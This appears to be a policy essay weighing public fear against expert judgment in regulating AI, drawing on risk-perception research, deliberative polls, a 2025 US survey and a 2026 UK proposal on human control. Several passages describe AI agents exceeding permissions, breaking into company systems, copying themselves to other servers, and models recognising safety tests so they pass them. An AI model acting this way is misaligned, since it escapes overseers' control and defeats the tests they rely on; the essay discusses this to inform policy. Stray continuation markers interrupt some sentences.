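People paid 18 times as much to avoid losing money when the chance of losing it was 99 times as high, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid an electric shock. A government that responded to this kind of fear would spend nearly as much on very unlikely disasters as on likely ones. Sunstein still wants governments to take fear into account, because it is unpleasant in itself and can make people change their behaviour at great cost. But he wants them to respond to people's values, not their factual mistakes, and to use expert analysis of costs and benefits as a check.

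Some fears about AI fit this account, such as those of the Koreans who still dreaded a self-driving taxi five times as safe as a human driver. Fear of extinction fits less well. With about 8 billion people alive, even the 0.38% chance that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament means an expected loss of about 30 million lives. The AI experts' estimate of 3% means 240 million. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure and is still very worried isn't neglecting probability, so an expert body that did the arithmetic might be more alarmed than the public.

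Multiplying a small probability by an enormous harm can justify almost any expense to prevent any disaster that nobody can rule out. The expert body would also have to decide whether to treat 0.38% as an estimate or a guess. Sunstein recognised this problem in *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that the precautions don't create equally serious dangers. That exception may cover the most important fear about AI.

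### Values that death counts leave out

Slovic and Fischhoff object that experts' calculations are not neutral, because someone has to choose which harms to count and how to count them, and different choices can reverse the answer. Slovic liked to use the example of American coal mines between 1950 and 1970. Accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell, so the country was getting its coal more safely. But deaths per thousand miners rose slightly, so the risk to each miner grew. The two measures moved in opposite directions because fewer miners were producing more coal.

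AI companies face a similar choice between reporting the rate of incidents and reporting the total. Suppose a company's agents exceed their permissions 10 times in a million tasks one year. The next year they do so only 5 times per million tasks, but customers give them 10 million tasks. The rate has halved, while the number of incidents has risen from 10 to 50. The company's engineers may reasonably report the rate, but people whose systems the agents might enter have more reason to care about the total.

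Slovic and Fischhoff argue that laypeople's judgments of risk reflect concerns that a count of expected deaths omits, such as whether the people at risk agreed to bear it, whether they benefit at all, and whether one accident could kill thousands. On this view, a regulator who dismisses public fear as ignorance may lose information about what people want protection from.

Many harms from AI involve no deaths, so a regulator who counted only deaths would miss them. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), described facial recognition that scans people in public without their consent, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason. The committee also found that people often don't know when AI affects their rights and may have no way to get redress.

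Sunstein doubts that lay judgments are as wise as this suggests. A high dread rating may reflect a considered view about consent or just a quick reaction to a frightening picture, and polls don't show which. One test is whether people would keep their concern if they were better informed. Suppose Grace opposes using AI in parole decisions because she thinks it makes more mistakes than judges do, and Hassan opposes it because he thinks a prisoner is owed an explanation from another person. Proof that the software made fewer mistakes would not answer Hassan's objection, but it should change Grace's mind, and a government has good reason to correct her belief if it is wrong.

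The same check works for concerns about losing control. The fear that a chatbot will become conscious and hate its makers depends on claims about computers that may be false. Another objection is that a few companies are taking a risk on everyone's behalf without asking. This objection holds whether the chance of disaster is 0.4% or 20%, although a higher chance makes it more serious.

### Risk disputes as disputes about society

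Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks both sides overlook why people disagree about risk. His theory, cultural cognition, is that people tend to accept or reject claims about danger depending on whether they fit their view of a good society. People who value individual freedom and private enterprise tend to doubt that industry causes harm, because admitting it would invite restrictions. People who value equality and shared responsibility are more willing to believe that industry causes harm, because they already see it as a source of unfairness.

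Kahan and colleagues found evidence that people use their values to decide which facts and experts to believe about risk. In one study, people were much more likely to accept a highly qualified scientist as an expert when the scientist's conclusion suited their cultural group. In another, people who understood science better were no more worried about climate change on average, but opposing cultural groups among them disagreed more. If Kahan is right, more facts or better experts will not settle a dispute about risk.

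In a 2006 review of Sunstein's book, Kahan, Slovic and two coauthors argued that a panel of experts who filtered out "irrational" fear would also filter out citizens' moral and political views. Kahan would rather have governments design policies that people with different values can support for different reasons. For example, supporters of equality might favour a law on AI testing because it restrains powerful companies, while supporters of private enterprise might favour it because it protects firms from a careless competitor.

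So far, American opinion on AI only partly fits this theory. Democrats and Republicans largely agree that human control is important, which would be surprising if the issue already divided people by worldview. But liberals and conservatives have moved apart on the risk of extinction. AI may be turning into the kind of dispute Kahan describes, which would give politicians an incentive to agree on rules before the division grows.

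Critics reply that the theory explains too little. Sjöberg made this objection to cultural theory, from which Kahan's work developed, although Kahan's measures differ from the ones Sjöberg criticised. A more basic objection is that some questions about danger have answers that don't depend on anyone's values. One example is whether an engineer can stop an agent that has copied itself to another company's servers. A regulator who treats that question only as a clash of worldviews would overlook that it has a factual answer.

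Kahan's theory also gives a reason to put less weight on fear. If people see harm in whatever they disapprove of, a law justified as preventing harm may impose one group's values on everyone else, as Kahan himself has warned. Someone who dislikes technology billionaires may sincerely believe that their products are dangerous, but the dislike is not a good reason to ban the products.

### When experts disagree or work for the companies

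Breyer's plan assumes that a group of experts can roughly agree on how dangerous something is. For loss of control over AI, the group's estimate depends on which experts are included and how their answers are combined.

Suppose a government sets up a panel of ten experts and will block a type of AI model if the panel puts the chance of catastrophe above 5%. Six experts say 1% and four say 20%. The government uses the mean, which is 8.6%, and blocks the model. If it had used the median, which is 1%, it would have allowed the model. Now suppose two of the experts who said 20% leave and two company researchers who say 1% replace them. The mean falls to 4.8%, so the model is allowed under either rule, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

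Choosing the threshold is also a value judgment. A 5% limit might suit people who expect large benefits from AI and seem reckless to people who expect none. AI experts have no special authority on how much risk other people should accept. When experts disagree this much, the case for listening to the public is stronger, but only on which risks are acceptable and how to act under uncertainty, because public fear doesn't show whose risk estimate is right.

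Experts who work for AI companies are harder to replace than outside experts, but also harder to trust. Company researchers have seen how unreleased models behave, and most of the 2026 break-ins became public because companies searched their own records. But these researchers may also gain from a lenient rule, or from a strict one that smaller competitors can't afford. A regulator could therefore require company staff to give evidence but leave the final judgment to people with no financial interest in it. It would also need outside experts who can test the models themselves, rather than only comment on what the company chooses to show them.

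Kahan's research suggests that people may reject even an independent expert whose conclusion offends them. Publishing the range of estimates, the reasons for them and each expert's interests would at least let critics see where they disagree.

### Three grounds of legitimacy

A decision is legitimate when the people subject to it have good reason to accept the authority behind it, even if they would have decided differently. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between the legitimacy a government gains by doing what its citizens want and the legitimacy it gains by solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added a third ground, the quality of the governing process, including whether it is open and accountable. A rule can do well on one of these grounds and badly on another.

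A rule requiring independent safety tests shows how this can happen. Polls suggest that Americans would support it, but its legitimacy would also depend on how the government wrote it and whether the tests worked. The table gives three invented versions of the rule.

| Version of the rule | Do people want it? | Is the procedure fair? | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators adopt tests after open hearings, but dangerous models can recognise them | Yes | Yes | No |
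| A regulator agrees on demanding tests in private with the largest companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| An open inquiry adopts effective tests that delay a popular AI tutor by a year | No | Yes | Yes |

The first version may be the most tempting for a politician, because voters can see that a test exists but can't easily see whether it works. Suppose companies submit 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. The test never fails a safe model and normally catches 80% of dangerous ones, so it catches 4 and passes 96, including 1 dangerous model. A model that passes therefore has about a 1% chance of being dangerous, down from 5% before the test. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do, it catches only 2. Then 3 of the 98 models that pass are dangerous, or about 3%. The test still helps, but anyone who assumes that a certified model has only a 1% chance of being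 dangerous will underestimate the danger by a factor of three.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in November 2026 that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

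In the second version, smaller companies and the public have good reason to complain even if the tests are excellent, because they had no chance to object and have to take the regulator's word that the largest companies did not write the rule to suit themselves. The third version may be the safest of the three, but voters could elect a government that repeals it.

Public fear should carry more weight for some purposes than for others. It is direct evidence of what people want, although polls with different answer options can give very different results. It also gives people a claim to a hearing, because anyone who imposes a danger on others owes them a justification. But it is poor evidence of whether a test will catch a dangerous model. A government can let public fear put loss of control on its agenda and influence how much risk to accept, while leaving the design of the tests to people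 who know how to build them.

### Joining analysis with deliberation

In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the US National Research Council, which advised the government on science, proposed a way to combine expert analysis with public judgment. The report criticised the usual sequence, in which experts measure a risk and officials then explain the result to the public. By then, the experts may have spent years studying something that the people affected don't care about.

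The council recommended that analysis and deliberation alternate from the start. Analysis uses systematic methods to answer factual questions. In deliberation, officials, experts and the people affected discuss and decide which questions matter and what the answers mean. The council set separate standards for the two. Analysts need to study the right questions and do the science properly, and organisers need to include the right people and give them a real chance to influence the result.

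For AI agents in hospitals, the process might start with patients and nurses saying what worries them. Patients might ask whether a person can overrule the agent, and nurses might ask whether they would still have the skills to work without it. Engineers would then measure how often staff stop an agent that is making a mistake. If staff succeed 98 times in 100, the group would discuss whether that is good enough for each task, such as ordering supplies or adjusting drug doses. It might accept 98% for supplies but ask the engineers to test a version that can't change a dose without a nurse's approval.

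This process suits AI better than Breyer's filter because it doesn't need experts to agree on a single probability. Its main drawback is that it is slow. A panel that meets for a year may finish reviewing a model after the company has already replaced it. The process is therefore better for settling lasting questions, such as who must be able to stop an agent, than for judging one model before its release.

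### What happens when people deliberate about AI

Several groups have tried deliberation on AI, often through Deliberative Polls, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, and have them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. Participants then answer the same questions again. A control group answers the questions without taking part in the discussions, so the organisers can tell whether views changed because of the event or something in the news.

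The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers a deliberative poll held in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed proposals in Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions about people. Samples of these sizes have margins of error of about 7 and 14 percentage points, so deliberative polls are better at showing how informed people reason than at measuring national opinion precisely.

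In an earlier Deliberative Poll, Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues had participants discuss AI's use in resettling refugees, helping people find work and deciding on parole. Participants became more supportive overall of using AI in such decisions once they knew more about the particular uses, according to *Science and Technology*, a page from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. Because the poll had a control group, it is better evidence that learning about AI increases support than a survey that merely finds informed people to be more supportive.

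Opinions also seem to change for good reasons. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of statements people made during deliberation, found that groups tended to move towards positions that participants had supported in discussion, especially with well-justified arguments. New arguments moved groups no more than familiar ones. Well-justified arguments can still be wrong or support bad policies, but the findings offer some reassurance that participants don't just follow whoever talks most.

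Learning more about AI won't necessarily remove people's fear of it. Those participants discussed particular uses in which officials could still overrule the software. Someone who spends a weekend learning how AI models broke into companies' computers might go home more worried. Finding out would require a deliberative poll on loss of control, which should report views on everyday uses separately from views on escaping agents.

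The choice of organiser matters too. Arnesen, Tai and Serban, in *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, analyse a deliberative poll that Stanford ran with Meta in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* presents results from the same collaboration on how people want chatbots to fit into society. Meta can act on the results directly, which is an advantage. But a company that helps choose the questions can ask how its chatbot should behave without asking whether it should build a more powerful one.

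California instead let every resident take part online. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. People with strong opinions are more likely to accept an open invitation, so these themes show the priorities of residents who were motivated to take part. A random sample might have ranked them differently.

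The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a more ambitious citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would remove the problem with Meta's poll, but it would also leave the assembly with no enforcement power, dependent on governments and companies choosing to follow its advice.

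### Whom Americans want to decide

In a 2025 survey, Americans favoured scientific organisations over politicians and companies to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, commissioned the survey from the polling firm Bryson Gillette, which interviewed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October. The institute's report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), shows that international scientific organisations ranked first, with national government agencies a close second. About half of respondents favoured some kind of scientific organisation.

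This complicates the dispute between Breyer and his critics. If people want experts to decide, a government that hands decisions to an expert body may be doing what the public asks. But respondents chose international and independent scientists, not company staff, and they answered without being told how much those scientists disagree. They may want someone competent and impartial in charge without having thought much about how to appoint such a person.

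The survey also found that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support several. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), regulating AI like medicines and regulating it like software were both among the three most popular approaches, although governments regulate medicines and software very differently. The results are therefore much better evidence that Americans want strict rules than of which rules they want.

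People who knew more about AI's abilities were more worried about superhuman AI. Respondents said whether AI could already do each of 16 things. The table groups them by how many they got right and gives the share of each group who considered a risk a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

| Risk | High score (24% of adults) | Moderate score (61%) | Low score (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 79% | 65% | 48% |
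| AI becoming impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Concentration of power | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Replacing human decision-making | 75% | 65% | 49% |

This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that fear of losing control comes from ignorance, because the 16 abilities included deceiving people and acting to avoid being shut down. Anyone who had read about such behaviour would score higher on knowledge and also have a reason to be afraid. People with low scores were also less likely to call most of AI's possible benefits a good reason to develop it, so they may have had weaker opinions on everything.

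Knowledge also affected whom people wanted in charge. Adults with low scores ranked technology companies highest, while those with high scores ranked international and then independent scientific organisations highest. Among people who work on AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group Bryson Gillette lists.

An advocacy group with an interest in results like these approved of the questions. Respondents read that many researchers believe superhuman AI could arrive within weeks or months of AI matching human experts. The description gave both sides, saying that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Even so, reading that AI could advance so quickly may have made respondents more inclined to support a pause.

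### What Burnham meant by human control

UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham made human control of AI an aim of foreign policy on 30 November 2026. He told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The AI Security Institute (2026) had briefed him on the risks in a letter the day before. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

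*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the agreement. The word "control" has more than one meaning in these guardrails.

| Guardrail | Main kind of control |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Technical |
| Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | Institutional |
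| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Institutional |
| AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Institutional, against misuse |

It makes sense to combine the guardrails, because institutional control depends on technical control, and a government can't tell whether a company has technical control unless someone outside the company checks. Burnham also said that elected governments should shape AI's future. This view of who should have institutional control differs from the preference for scientific organisations in the American survey. The two views could be combined if governments made the decisions and independent scientists did the checking, which is roughly what the third guardrail describes.

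None of the four guardrails gives people personal control. A company could meet all of them while its customers used AI to reject job applications without telling anyone. An international agreement on stopping self-improving AI would not help an applicant who wants a human to reconsider the decision. The harms that the Joint Committee on Human Rights described in September are closer to what would concern that applicant.

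When officials promise human involvement in AI, they may mean only that a human will be accountable. In a House of Lords debate in June, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), a government speaker promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in military AI and explained that humans would be accountable for the use of force. But a person can be accountable for what a weapon does without having been able to stop it. People in nine countries were least willing to accept a weapon that kills without human intervention, so a policy that only named a responsible officer might not satisfy them.

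US President Donald Trump has placed control of AI in his own office. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes Trump's September post that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Burnham, who is offering international rules, told the committee that he wanted human control "at every level" of AI development. Both men could tell voters that humans will stay in control, though Trump is offering his own judgment as the safeguard.

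People probably differ in which of these things they mean, and some probably want to choose when AI affects their own lives. A pollster could find out by describing several situations and asking whether humans are in control in each. In one, a company can shut down its model but applicants can't appeal its decisions. In another, applicants can appeal, but the company isn't sure it could stop the model. If most people said humans were in control only when both safeguards existed, Burnham's compact would cover only part of what they were asking for.
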